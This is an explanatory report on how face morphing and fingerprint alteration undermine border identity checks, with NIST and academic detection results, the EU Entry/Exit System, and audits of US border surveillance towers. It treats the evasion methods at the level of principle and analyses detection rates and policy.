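Better face recognition has not solved the problem either. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST compared leading developers' algorithms over seven years. They missed far fewer matches on ordinary photographs but were little or no less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. One likely reason is that an algorithm that learns to recognise people despite ageing and bad light also recognises them despite blending. NIST hopes that software that can tell twins apart would also deal with morphs, since both tasks require it to reject a face that is very similar but not the same.

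### Genuine passports with a misleading photograph

Many countries let applicants supply their own photograph, on paper or as a file. An accomplice applies in their own name with the morphed photograph, which looks enough like them for the official to accept it. The authority then issues a real passport, so inspecting the document at the border reveals no forgery. NIST's guidance for agencies, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), calls the result a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document.

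The gate then compares the traveller with the photograph it was given, finds a resemblance and opens. It has worked as designed, but the photograph matches more than one person. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets passport standards, wants a biometric feature to link each document to its legitimate holder. In the talk *EINSTEIN Project*, Busch (2026), a biometrics professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sums up this principle as one individual, one passport.

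The official at the passport office often has only one photograph and nothing trustworthy to compare it with. The border gate compares the traveller's live face with the passport photograph, but that photograph is already morphed, and a sharper camera at the gate would not correct it.

### From one forged passport to an organised service

The first known case predates the Bologna paper. According to the white paper *Facial morphing* (2019), the German Federal Police discovered in 2013 that someone had presented a forged British passport with a morph fixed over the original photograph. By 2019, at least four European countries had reported genuine passports issued with morphed photographs.

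In 2018 a German activist group blended a member's face with that of the EU's foreign policy chief and used the image to obtain an authentic German passport (Busch 2022, *Face Image Morphing*). The applicant wanted to expose a weakness in the passport procedure, so the case shows that such an application could succeed but not how often criminals make one.

The best-documented criminal cases come from Slovenia. In September 2021 a Slovenian police officer, Matjaž Torkar, reported that airport police in Ljubljana had found more than 40 morphed passport photographs in 12 months. The users were Albanians who wanted to reach Canada. A criminal group sold them Slovenian citizens' passports together with a route through Vienna and Warsaw.

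Torkar answered questions about the cases at a 2022 conference. In the log, published by NIST (2022), he wrote that police had confirmed every case as a morph and identified all the owners and users. Investigators also obtained two of the passports and found that the stored fingerprints matched the real owner, which helped them prosecute that person.

In Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, Busch says that people trying to flee Mali for Europe also buy passports with morphed photographs. Some of these people may qualify for asylum, so not all users are fugitives like the man in the Bologna story.

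### Four counts that disagree

| Who counted | Period | Morphs found |
|---|---|---|
| Airport police in Ljubljana | 12 months to September 2021 | More than 40 |
| 20 agencies in 19 countries, in a survey by the EU research project iMARS | Up to April 2024 | None at about half, one to five at each of the others |
| Border inspectors around Europe, according to Science Norway | Not stated | Over 1,000 |
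| 112 respondents to a survey at a NIST conference | 2024 | Over 200 each for ten respondents, at least 50 each for another six |

Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes the survey of agencies, which included passport offices, police forces and ministries. Ten agencies with at most five cases each could have found no more than 50 in total, only slightly more than one Slovenian airport found in a year. Either the Ljubljana force did not take part or its cases were recorded elsewhere.

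Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports the conference survey. The 16 respondents who reported the most incidents would account for at least 2,300 if no two of them counted the same ones. But colleagues from one agency may have reported the same cases, and "incidents" could include suspected morphs as well as confirmed ones. A conference on face recognition also attracts people who already have a problem with it. Science Norway gives no source for its figure of over 1,000, so readers cannot check whether it counts passports, travellers or attempts.

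The counts also depend on how hard each agency looked. The Slovenian cases shared a nationality, a destination and a route, so the first discoveries could have helped officers decide whom to check next. An agency with no such lead and no detection software could issue morphed passports for years without finding any. Some agencies in the iMARS survey had recorded more than a hundred photographs manipulated in other ways, so a low morph count does not mean an agency never examines photographs.

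Human checks uncovered a majority of the cases in the iMARS survey, and Ngan and Grother attribute the known cases they cite to traditional border and immigration work. Recorded cases therefore overrepresent morphs that were accompanied by something else suspicious, such as an odd itinerary. Asked how frequent the attacks are, Busch said the question was impossible to answer.

### Detection from one picture, two pictures or a video

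Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in a photograph. For example, each camera adds its own faint pattern of noise, and a morph may contain a mixture of two. A passport office can use such a detector even for a first application, when it has no earlier picture of the person.

These detectors work well on the kinds of morph in their training data and often very poorly on others. A 2020 edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own method.

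Developers have since reported much better figures from their own tests. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports an average equal error rate of 3.58% for a single-image detector, meaning that at one threshold it misses 3.58% of morphs and wrongly flags the same share of genuine pictures. The detector's developers assembled the training data and chose the types of morph for the test. NIST tests on images that developers have never seen, which is closer to what a passport office faces. Even if the detector performed as well in service, the office would have to investigate nearly 36,000 honest people for every million applications.

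Paper photographs make detection harder. In the 2020 test, most algorithms classified the majority of printed and rescanned pictures as morphs, including genuine ones. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) still describes single-image detectors as fragile on such pictures, which is a good reason for authorities to stop accepting paper photographs.

Comparison detectors, which researchers call differential, also use a second, trusted picture, such as one taken at the gate. In one widely used design, a neural network turns both pictures into templates, and another program, trained on genuine and morphed pairs, looks for the kind of difference between them that a second person's features produce. Ordinary face recognition checks only whether the two faces are similar enough. A related method, demorphing, tries to remove the live traveller's contribution from the passport photograph and reconstruct the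 other face, which could give investigators a lead on the accomplice.

Ngan and Grother found that comparison detectors perform more consistently across different morphing methods. In Ngan's May 2026 example, one of the leading algorithms caught about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. The best algorithms do better on crude morphs, approaching the 2% rates of missed morphs and false alarms that experts consider workable.

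If a border authority ran the 72% detector on a million travellers, ten of whom carried a morphed passport, it would flag about seven of the ten, along with about 10,000 honest people. The summary table in NIST's *FATE MORPH* uses a stricter setting of three false alarms per thousand genuine photographs. At that setting, the detector would wrongly flag only about 3,000 travellers, but it would also catch fewer morphs.

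Ngan therefore suggests running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged passports afterwards. This would delay nobody and would begin to show how common morphs are. If investigators confirmed 72 morphs among the flagged passports, and the 72% detection rate held for morphs in circulation, about 100 morphs would have passed through in total. The rate might not hold, because criminals' morphs may differ from NIST's. Investigators would also still have to work through thousands of false alarms.

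Some gates record a short video, which gives a detector several live pictures to compare with the passport photograph. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* explains that the software can give poor frames less weight or drop them. A 2026 competition for such detectors drew 24 valid entries. Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna called the results promising but said researchers needed larger datasets. The extra frames should help with blur and awkward angles, but they add less evidence than the same number of independent checks would, because every frame shows nearly the same face and the software compares them all with the same passport photograph.

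Passport offices can also search a new photograph against those of previous applicants. Ngan and Grother expect a genuine renewal to return the applicant's own earlier pictures with very high scores, and a morph to return somewhat lower scores, possibly for two different people. In the Slovenian cases, the foreigners who used the passports may never have been in the Slovenian database, so a search might have returned only the owner. The only warning would then have been a lower score, which ageing or injury can also cause.

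### What 572 people could spot

*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 469 professionals and 103 students could tell genuine photographs from morphs. The professionals were mainly government employees from more than 40 countries. Each participant judged 400 pairs, each containing a doubtful photograph and a trusted live picture. Of the professionals, 410 also judged 180 photographs without a live picture for comparison.

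Each score below is the average of the share of morphs that people caught and the share of genuine photographs they accepted. A person who guessed would score 50% on average.

| Group | People in the paired test | Score with a live photograph | Score with a single photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 73% | 65% |
| Second-line document examiners | 40 | 69% | 63% |
| Border guards | 30 | 65% | 55% |
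| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 150 | 63% | 57% |
| First-line document examiners | 38 | 61% | 58% |
| All professionals | 469 | 64% | 59% |
| Students | 103 | 57% | Not tested |

The study gives the same two scores for border guards and for a mixed group labelled "other", which is probably a copying error. The scores probably belong to the border guards. If they belonged to the other group, the overall averages would imply that guards did worse with a live photograph to help them (about 52%) than without one (about 71%).

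Individual scores ranged from 20% to 99.5%. Among the case handlers, who decide on passport applications, 26% did worse than chance. Twelve of the 44 face comparison experts scored above 90%. Years of training in comparing faces or examining documents made no significant difference to the paired results, but practice during the test did seem to help. In a random sample of participants, the average score rose from 58% on the first hundred pairs to 69% on the last hundred. Godage and colleagues warn that showing participants their scores during the test may have influenced this improvement.

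These judgements would be unworkable at a border. On digital pictures, the average professional missed 39% of morphs and rejected 37% of genuine photographs. No officer could turn away more than a third of honest travellers, so an equally skilled officer would have to accept far more photographs and would miss more morphs. The participants also knew that they were looking for morphs. At the 2022 conference, Una Kelly suggested that people would probably do worse if they knew that only a tiny fraction of the pictures were morphs. Kiran Raja, one of the study's researchers, replied that it had measured both kinds of error, but that does not address how people behave when morphs are rare.

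Software did better in the same study, but not consistently. The best comparison detector scored 98%, missing no morphs and wrongly flagging 4% of genuine pictures, which is consistent with two errors in 48. Another called every picture a morph and so scored 50%. Godage and colleagues report 73% accuracy for one single-image detector on digital pictures, but the error rates they give for it imply 60%, because it wrongly flagged 77% of the genuine photographs. The professionals averaged 58% on those pictures.

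Other experiments suggest that brief training has a limited effect. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde reported that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of morphs as a match for the fraudster, and that explaining morphs to people improved this by only 10%. He recommends choosing front-line staff with a natural talent for matching unfamiliar faces.

### The resistance measure in ISO/IEC 20059:2025

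NIST counts the morphs that match both people separately for each algorithm, but a traveller with a morphed passport may have to pass several gates, in different countries and with different software. The international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 addresses this with a measure called Morphing Attack Potential.

Testers use several recognition systems to compare each morph with several fresh photographs of each person blended into it. They record the results in a table whose rows give a number of recognition attempts and whose columns give a number of systems. Each cell shows the share of morphs that matched both people in at least that many attempts on at least that many systems.

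Suppose there are 100 morphs, three systems and five fresh photographs of each person. If 80 morphs match both people at least once on at least one system, the first cell is 80%. If only 15 match both people in all five attempts on all three systems, the last cell is 15%. Both people could use passports with those 15 morphs almost anywhere, but the other 65 might work only once, on one system.

A low percentage in the last cell is only partly reassuring, because a passport that fails on some systems may still open the gate at one border. The result also applies only to the morphs and systems tested. Annalisa Franco, who co-wrote *The Magic Passport*, has used the measure in early research that suggests recognition systems are becoming more resistant while attacks also improve. This finding is somewhat more hopeful than NIST's seven-year comparison.

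The standard also defines the two error rates for morph detectors: the share of morphs they accept as genuine and the share of genuine photographs they flag. NIST adopted the standard's terms in 2025, which should make results from different laboratories easier to compare. Neither rate measures how often criminals try to use morphs.

### Supervised photographs

The most direct remedy is for the authority to take the photograph itself, with an official present, so that the applicant never handles the file. Ngan and Grother say this significantly reduces the threat. The drawback is that the office can be far away. They suggest certified photographers in places such as town halls or post offices, who would send pictures directly and securely to the authority. Unattended booths are less trustworthy because someone could show the camera a picture instead of a face.

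EU law only encourages national authorities to capture the face in person. Under recital 32 of Regulation 2019/1157, which covers identity cards, member states "could consider" having them do so. In an article on a website about morphing, Busch described this as weak and noted that only a few countries, such as Sweden and Norway, did this.

Germany passed a law on morphed passport photographs in 2020. Biometric Update reported that German authorities were to accept only biometric photographs for passports, identity cards and immigration documents from May 2025. Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned printer, has installed capture devices at about 5,500 places. Each records a one-second video, picks the best of up to 30 images and checks for presentation attacks. Private suppliers have installed other devices.

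In August 2025 officials took roughly half of the photographs on site. The rest arrived from a digital camera, as a scan or through the cloud. German rules allow cloud delivery under set procedures, so these photographs were not necessarily unsafe, but their security depends on whoever took and sent them. One supplier said that staff must be able to see the on-site devices at all times, which ruled out many of the lobbies and waiting rooms that had space for them.

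Supervised capture protects only the passports issued under it. A gate in Frankfurt must still read passports from countries that accept uploaded pictures, and a fraudster can apply where the rules are weakest. Criminals may also start with other identity documents, so experts quoted in Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks* want those protected as well as passports are, to keep false information in them from being carried into passports.

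### Morphed passports that remain valid

Passports already in use remain valid when the rules tighten. A ten-year passport issued in April 2025, just before the German change, is valid until 2035. If holders renew at an even rate, only about a sixth of ten-year passports will have been replaced by the end of 2026.

Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate says that ageing also makes morphs much harder for both people and algorithms to detect as a passport approaches ten years old. A difference between the traveller and the photograph could come from another person's features blended into the photograph or from the traveller's ageing. Lowering the alert threshold for old passports would catch more morphs, but it would also flag more honest travellers whose faces have changed through age, illness or surgery.

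Officials can also catch a morphed photograph when the passport is renewed. If they take the new photograph themselves, they can trust that it shows only the owner, and a comparison detector can check the old one against it for traces of another person. EINSTEIN, an EU-funded research project, has built a checking service for online applications and demonstrated it on passport renewals. In May 2026 Busch reported that field tests with the UK Home Office were under way.

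This check works only if the owner comes back to renew the passport, and by then the other person may have travelled on it for ten years. Jonathan Boyle of the University of Reading, who works on EINSTEIN, would ideally like single-image detectors to screen the photographs already on file, but Biometric Update's *EU research projects target face morph attacks threatening border, identity systems* describes this as impractical. With several million stored photographs, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce tens of thousands of cases to investigate, and in most of them officials would have to ask the holder to come in for a new photograph.

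## Altered fingerprints and border databases

Travellers give their fingerprints in person, so they cannot submit an edited file as they might with a passport photograph. Many countries keep the prints of people they have deported and compare new arrivals with them. A small number of people have damaged their own fingers to make the comparison fail.

### What a fingerprint search compares

Examiners use the term minutiae for the points where fingertip ridges end or fork. Soweon Yoon, then a graduate student at Michigan State University, told Voice of America that a typical print has about 100. Matching software records their positions, looks for an arrangement that two prints share, and checks whether their similarity score passes a threshold, as face recognition does.

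*Altered Fingerprints* (Yoon, Feng and Jain, 2012) distinguishes altered fingers from fake ones. An impostor typically uses a fake finger because they have to match somebody else's record. A deportee or fugitive avoiding their own record doesn't have to reproduce a particular pattern, so they can alter their own fingers instead.

The team tested a commercial program on 1,335 altered prints whose owners had given natural prints of the same fingers at an earlier arrest. The program linked 17% of them to the earlier print, at a threshold that produced no false matches on a separate set of 2,000 fingers. A search through millions of records usually needs a stricter threshold, which would lower the 17%. But agencies normally compare several fingers at once, and an undamaged area on one of them may be enough for a match.

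A failed match doesn't always protect the person. In 1995 police in Florida arrested a man with a false passport and altered prints. Examiners reconstructed the original patterns by hand, searched the FBI's files and, after two weeks, identified him as a fugitive drug offender.

### The woman who returned to Japan

Since November 2007, Japan has required most foreign visitors aged 16 or over to give fingerprints and a facial photograph on arrival. Japan's Ministry of Justice says one benefit is that officers can more easily catch deported people who return on forged or altered passports.

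The Register's *Surgery fools Japan's fingerprint checks* (2009) described a 27-year-old Chinese woman whom Japan had deported in 2007. In December 2008 she returned through Kansai Airport with altered prints and someone else's passport, and the fingerprint check did not identify her. Police arrested her about eleven months later over a sham marriage to a Japanese man, noticed scars on her fingers and investigated. She said she had paid 1.3 million yen, then about £9,000, for the surgery.

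The fingerprint system played no part in her discovery, though it had played some part in four earlier cases. SecureIDNews' *Japanese biometrics system reporting success* (2009) reported in June that officials at Narita airport could not take usable prints from four people, so they checked their faces and found that all four had tried to alter their fingerprints. The woman at Kansai presumably gave readable prints, so nobody had a reason to look again.

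Yoon and colleagues concluded that almost everyone known to have altered their prints had been discovered by some means other than the fingerprint system. They thought it extremely difficult to estimate how many people had altered their prints successfully. In 2014 the FBI identified 412 records in its database that indicated deliberate alteration, but that number includes only recognised alterations.

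### Asylum seekers and Eurodac

Eurodac is the EU's fingerprint database of asylum seekers and irregular migrants. It supports the Dublin system, which makes one member state, often the first one a person entered, responsible for deciding the asylum claim. A match can therefore lead to a transfer back to a country the person was trying to leave.

Some people have injured themselves to prevent that. e-ERIM, an online reference work on migration hosted by Croatia's Institute of Ethnology and Folklore Research, gives fieldwork accounts of people who damaged their fingertips after officials had fingerprinted them, because they feared deportation. It also cites a 2006 study by Jonathan Aus that found the same in Sweden as early as Eurodac's first year. A member of the Swedish Migration Board told Aus of scarred fingers and patterns "entirely destroyed". Yoon and colleagues cite press reports of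 hundreds of such cases. These accounts are all second-hand, and none shows how many people avoided a match.

Damaging their fingerprints also creates legal trouble for people who may have a good claim to protection. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) found in *Fundamental rights implications of the obligation to provide fingerprints for Eurodac* (2015) that officers had used disproportionate force to get prints, and that some member states had detained people to make them comply. According to FRA, such detention must be exceptional and authorities should never use it against vulnerable people, and it is difficult to imagine a case in which force would be justified. The refugee council ECRE (2015) had also raised concerns about detaining asylum seekers who refuse to give fingerprints.

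Refusing to give fingerprints does not cancel the state's duty of non-refoulement, which forbids sending people back to persecution or serious harm. Guidance for officials published by Poland's data protection authority, UODO, distinguishes people who refuse from people who physically cannot give prints, and recommends repeated explanation and counselling to reduce the risk of coercion. FRA expects more people to cooperate if they trust the procedure and if the Dublin rules on reuniting families work smoothly. Unlike detectors, these changes would reduce the motive for self-injury.

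### Software that looks for altered prints

A matching system treats an altered fingerprint as a different person's, so Yoon and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a print looks natural, without trying to identify its owner.

On an undamaged finger, the direction of the ridges changes smoothly except around a few points, such as the centre of a whorl. The program fits a smooth model to the ridge directions and measures where the actual ridges differ from it. It also maps the minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. A scar interrupts many ridges, and the program counts each interruption as a ridge ending, so minutiae crowd together along the scar. A classifier trained on natural and altered prints combines the two measurements into one score.

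A program for detecting altered fingerprints flagged 70.2% of 4,433 altered prints, taken from 270 people and supplied by a law enforcement agency. It also flagged 2.1% of 27,000 natural prints from a NIST collection. A standard image-quality program, set to the same false alarm rate, flagged only 31.6% of the altered prints, because many of them produce clear images.

Border and police systems usually deal with people rather than single fingers, so the team also tested a rule that flagged a person when most of their ten fingers looked altered. The rule fits the evidence because 85% of the altered sets had more than five altered fingers, while an accident usually damages one or two. It caught 66.4% of the altered sets at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, or about eight of 2,700 people.

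Tabassi, Chugh and colleagues later trained a neural network on the images themselves (*Altered Fingerprints*, 2018). They also list earlier results, including one that Ellingsgaard and Busch obtained with a much smaller collection.

| Test | Altered prints | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, single fingers | 4,433 | 70.2% | 2.1% |
| Yoon and colleagues, whole people | 453 sets of ten fingers | 66.4% | 0.3% |
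| Yoon and colleagues, images from a second agency | 254 | 33.1% | 2.1% |
| Ellingsgaard and Busch | 116 | 92.0% | 2.3% |
| Tabassi and colleagues | 4,815 | 99.2% | 2% |

The third row matters most to anyone buying such software. Detection fell by more than half when Yoon and colleagues trained their program on one agency's prints and tested it on another's, which differed in compression, resolution and format.

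The 99.2% probably overstates how well the neural network would perform elsewhere. Its 4,815 altered prints also came from only 270 people, one of whom contributed 137. Tabassi and colleagues kept the training images separate from the test images, but they do not report keeping each person's prints in only one of the two sets. If they split the collection by image, the network was nearly always tested on people whose other altered prints it had been trained on.

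Giudice, Litrico and Battiato (2020), in *Single architecture and multiple task deep neural network for altered fingerprint analysis*, reported 98.2% accuracy in telling altered prints from real ones. They used a public collection of prints altered by a computer program, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works on injured fingers. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors were missed alterations and how many were false alarms.

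Because real altered fingerprints are scarce, Tabassi and colleagues generated 4,060 artificial ones. These averaged 11 on a quality scale from 0 to 100, compared with 27 for real altered prints and 46 for unaltered ones. A detector trained on the artificial prints might learn to look for lower-quality images than real evaders present.

The labels themselves are uncertain. Three clear prints from the NIST collection, counted as false alarms for Yoon and colleagues' program, looked altered on inspection. Tabassi and colleagues found what appeared to be altered prints labelled as unaltered, and vice versa. Some of the false alarms in the table may therefore be correct detections.

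### People whose damage is innocent

A person who damages a fingerprint to avoid a match leaves damage that an officer may notice, much as the man in Romford drew notice by covering his face. A damaged print is therefore useful as a warning, but the damage can have many causes. Age and manual work wear ridges down, and Tabassi and colleagues give bricklayers as an example. Yoon and colleagues mention leprosy and the side effects of a cancer drug. Software that measures broken or missing ridges cannot identify the cause.

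The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common altered prints are among the people checked. If ten in a million air travellers had altered prints, then at the person-level rates above the program would flag about seven of them and about 3,000 other people, so only about one flag in 400 would be correct. If ten in every 1,000 applicants at an asylum office had altered prints, it would flag about seven of them and three others, so most flags would be correct.

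The second calculation assumes that asylum applicants have fingerprints like those in the NIST collection. If many applicants had done years of heavy manual work and the false alarm rate were 3% instead of 0.3%, the program would wrongly flag about 30 people while correctly flagging the same seven, so four flags in five would be wrong. Nobody has published a false alarm rate for manual workers as a group, or for people with skin disease, so an agency would have to measure it on its own applicants.

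Yoon and colleagues consider false alarms on poor prints acceptable because someone has to check such prints by hand anyway. That is reasonable at an airport, where a second check may take a few minutes, but harder to accept in an asylum office. FRA reports that when authorities struggle to get good prints, they sometimes suspect the person of injuring their fingertips on purpose, and the same authorities may have the power to detain. A former bricklayer whose prints are worn from work could be wrongly suspected.

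### Faces and fingerprints in the Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short stays in 29 European countries. Travellers give four fingerprints and a facial image (Biometric Update, *EES to be fully operational by April 2026*, 2025), but children under 12 give no fingerprints. If the system searches both, a match on either can link a person to an earlier file, so altering only one is no longer enough to avoid being identified.

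Under the system, a listed person who borrows a passport must avoid matching their own file and, if the passport's owner has already travelled, must also match the owner's. Altered fingerprints help only with the first. Biometric Update reported that the system had already exposed people trying to enter or leave on a different passport. The system would also tell apart two travellers sharing a passport with a morphed photograph, unless the passport came from an EU country, because EU citizens are not registered.

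A border system can collect fingerprints and face photographs without searching both. Japan was already taking photographs in 2008, and the deported woman still got through. Finding a deportee under a new name requires searching all the stored faces, not just checking the passport photograph, and a large search produces many wrong candidates. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 17 million faces would return about 17 wrong people for each traveller. Requiring a fingerprint match as well would remove nearly all of them, but the system would then miss people with altered fingerprints. RAND's advice on combining sensors involves the same trade-off.

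The law exempts people who cannot give prints. eu-LISA (2026), the EU agency that runs the system, counted 978,940 people exempt from fingerprinting in the first quarter of 2026, up from 492,345 in the last quarter of 2025, when fewer crossings were using it. The total combines children under 12 with people who are physically unable to give prints, so it doesn't show how common unreadable fingers are. Separate figures would give the first large estimate of how many travellers could come under false suspicion.

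Few people openly refuse to give biometric data. Only 17 of the 19,985 people turned away that quarter had done so. Another 2,705 were the subject of an alert in the police database that Schengen countries share, but eu-LISA does not say whether a name, a document or a fingerprint revealed them. For August 2026, *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives figures of more than 160 million entries and exits and more than 50,000 refusals. Over 1,500 of the refusals concerned people the European Commission called a serious security risk, but these figures also don't show how those people were identified.

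The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) has officially operated at every external Schengen border since 10 April 2026 (Wahl, *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*, 2026), but some crossings do not always collect biometrics. Macdonald's *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (2026) reported in August that authorities were having to switch the system off when too many passengers arrived. In September, at least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, kept permission to suspend biometric collection at some crossings (Deccan Chronicle, *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks*, 2026). Liang's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (2026) described the permission as informal and open-ended, although Brussels had earlier ruled out an extension.

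In October the EU's home affairs commissioner, Magnus Brunner, blamed member states for problems with the Entry/Exit System at airports, saying they had had enough time to prepare, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, havalimanlarında uygulanan Giriş/Çıkış Sistemi'ndeki aksaklıklardan üye ülkeleri sorumlu tuttu*. Suspending checks also affects later ones, because a first-time visitor who enters without giving a face image or fingerprints leaves nothing for the next officer to compare.

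## Camera towers on the United States–Mexico border

Fingerprint and face checks work only on people who come to an official crossing. Between crossings, the US Border Patrol has to find people before anyone can identify them, and it has relied partly on camera towers since the late 1990s. The Border Patrol is part of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its newest towers use software to classify moving objects as people, animals or vehicles. Auditors have criticised successive versions of the towers for about twenty years, and nobody yet knows what share of the people who pass them go unnoticed.

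### From the "virtual fence" to automatic classification

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the towers, traces them to a 1997 programme of cameras, sensors and databases. The department's inspector general later found that the programme produced few arrests relative to its detections and led staff to spend time on legitimate activity. Officials replaced it around 2004 and soon abandoned the replacement.

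The next project was SBInet, a planned chain of towers that the press called a "virtual fence". Government auditors found that new defects were generally appearing faster than engineers could fix old ones. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano cancelled the project in January 2011. By then it had cost nearly $1 billion over five years and covered 53 miles of the border, according to the National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group.

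CBP later bought three kinds of tower and put some of them on former SBInet sites. *CBP Has Improved Southwest Border Technology, but Significant Challenges Remain*, a 2021 audit by the DHS inspector general, describes how they differ. Staff at a Border Patrol station steer the cameras of a remote video surveillance system. Integrated fixed towers detect and track moving objects over long distances and send the information to a command centre. Autonomous towers, which CBP began installing in 2019, classify what they detect and alert agents only to people.

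Sorting people from animals saves a great deal of staff time, but it adds another way to miss someone. Suppose 1,000 animals and 20 people move past a tower in one night. A plain motion alarm would go off 1,020 times. Software that mistakes 1% of the animals for people and correctly identifies 95% of the people would raise 29 alerts, 19 of them correct. It would class the remaining person as an animal, and no agent would look at the picture.

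### Tower numbers and funding in 2026

| Count | What it covers | Towers |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2026 | Installed on all US borders | 803 |
| CBP budget request for fiscal 2027 | Network including 95 towers still to be built | 890 |
| EFF map | Mexican border only | more than 465 |
| GAO, 2026 | Planned total by March 2034 | about 2,300 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives 803 installed towers on one page of its 2026 assessment and 830 on the next. The first figure is probably right, because officials reach the planned total of 2,300 by adding 1,497 new towers to 803. They plan to put the new towers in coastal and maritime areas, so the network will nearly triple in size without a similar increase on the land border with Mexico.

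Cost estimates vary widely. CBP officials expect about $1 billion from the 2025 budget law for new towers and upgrades. Government Technology (2026) reports that the law put $6 billion into AI towers, but that sum probably covers other border technology too. *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) gives a cost of $1.4 billion for the next 175 towers, or $8 million each. In 2024, DHS approved $34 million for up to 42 autonomous towers, about $0.8 million each, so the $8 million figure presumably includes years of running costs or other parts of the programme.

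FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* lists annual budgets of $174 million for fiscal 2024 and nearly $102 million for 2025, and requests of $138.7 million for 2026 and $96.6 million for 2027. CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told Congress in 2026 that four suppliers had passed an "autonomy test" and would soon face a second. Passing does not show what share of people a tower detects in ordinary use. GAO noted that CBP had not begun testing future towers against the programme's requirements.

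### What auditors found

According to an internal Border Patrol memo from October 2024, obtained by NBC News and quoted by Reason, about 150 of 500 cameras in the remote video system were not working. Unlike the sensors that attackers destroyed at the Gaza barrier a year earlier, these cameras were out of service because of technical faults and slow repairs. One complication was that the Federal Aviation Administration handled the repair contracts.

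CBP officials told GAO that spare parts and new equipment had made the older towers more reliable since February 2025. They said they had enough money to install towers as planned through fiscal 2028, but needed more than they had budgeted to keep them running. Without the extra money, towers could fail as they did in 2024 even as the network grows.

Towers also need people to watch the screens and reach whoever appears on them. The inspector general reported in 2021 that the Border Patrol lacked the staff to make full use of its equipment. CBP had installed only about 28% of the surveillance and tunnel-detection technology it had planned, despite receiving more than $700 million since 2017. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found that the agency was still struggling to staff the specialist job of monitoring cameras on the Canadian border.

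The most persistent criticism is that CBP cannot show what the towers achieve. Agents record an "asset assist" when a technology contributes to an arrest or seizure, but GAO found in 2017 that they sometimes credited the wrong technology. Stations in the Rio Grande Valley, in Texas, attributed about 500 assists in six months to integrated fixed towers, although all of those towers were in Arizona.

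In 2014 GAO recommended that CBP analyse what its surveillance technology contributes. Seven years later, according to HSToday, a trade publication, the Border Patrol was still developing a model to do so. The inspector general found in 2021 that CBP had no standard process or accurate data for judging effectiveness. Since DHS merged its tower programmes in 2022, it has run the combined programme without an approved baseline, the document that sets goals for cost, schedule and performance. A tower could meet the programme's three main performance requirements, which cover detection, availability and data transmission, without leading to an arrest.

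### People seen but not caught, and people never seen

"Gotaway" is the Border Patrol's term for someone whom agents detect entering unlawfully but who is neither caught nor turns back. Agents may have seen the person on camera or found only fresh footprints or a triggered ground sensor. The number of gotaways recorded therefore depends on how well agents can detect crossings.

The recorded number of gotaways, people known to have got past the Border Patrol, can rise because surveillance has improved or fall because it has got worse, for example when cameras break. If 1,000 people get past in a month and agents find evidence of 400, new towers that reveal another 300 would raise the recorded number from 400 to 700, although just as many people got through.

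The number of people who cross without leaving a trace can only be estimated. DHS has used a method called repeated trials, which relies on fingerprints to recognise people whom agents have arrested before. If everyone whom agents arrest and return to Mexico tries again, and the chance of arrest is the same on each attempt, then the share of them arrested again equals that chance.

If agents make 1,000 arrests and half of the people they return are arrested again, the chance of arrest is 50%. That implies about 2,000 attempts, of which about 1,000 succeeded. If agents recorded 600 gotaways, about 400 entries went unnoticed.

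The estimate depends heavily on the first assumption. If a fifth of the returned people go home instead of trying again, only 40% will be arrested a second time. The method would then imply 2,500 attempts and 1,500 successes, and the estimate of unnoticed entries would rise from 400 to 900 even though nothing at the border had changed. Statisticians can correct for people who give up, but only if they know how many do.

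The method also assumes that people who are never caught resemble those who are. An experienced smuggling guide whom agents have never arrested does not affect the re-arrest rate. DHS therefore has a problem similar to the one that left the operators in Paris without a miss rate, but with far more ground to cover and no complete footage to check.

Arrest totals alone do not show how much the towers contribute. Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*, reports 98,708 arrests on the Mexican border in fiscal 2026, compared with about 850,000 in fiscal 2019. A drop this large almost certainly means that far fewer people crossed, but enforcement policy also changed greatly over the same period.

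### Evidence that people go around the towers

RAND's *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures*, a 2020 study that DHS paid for, compared arrests in different zones as CBP introduced surveillance technology. Its most robust result was that arrests fell in zones that received integrated fixed towers. RAND concluded there was strong evidence that the towers deterred some migrants from crossing there, but stressed that the results were ambiguous and the number of deployments was small.

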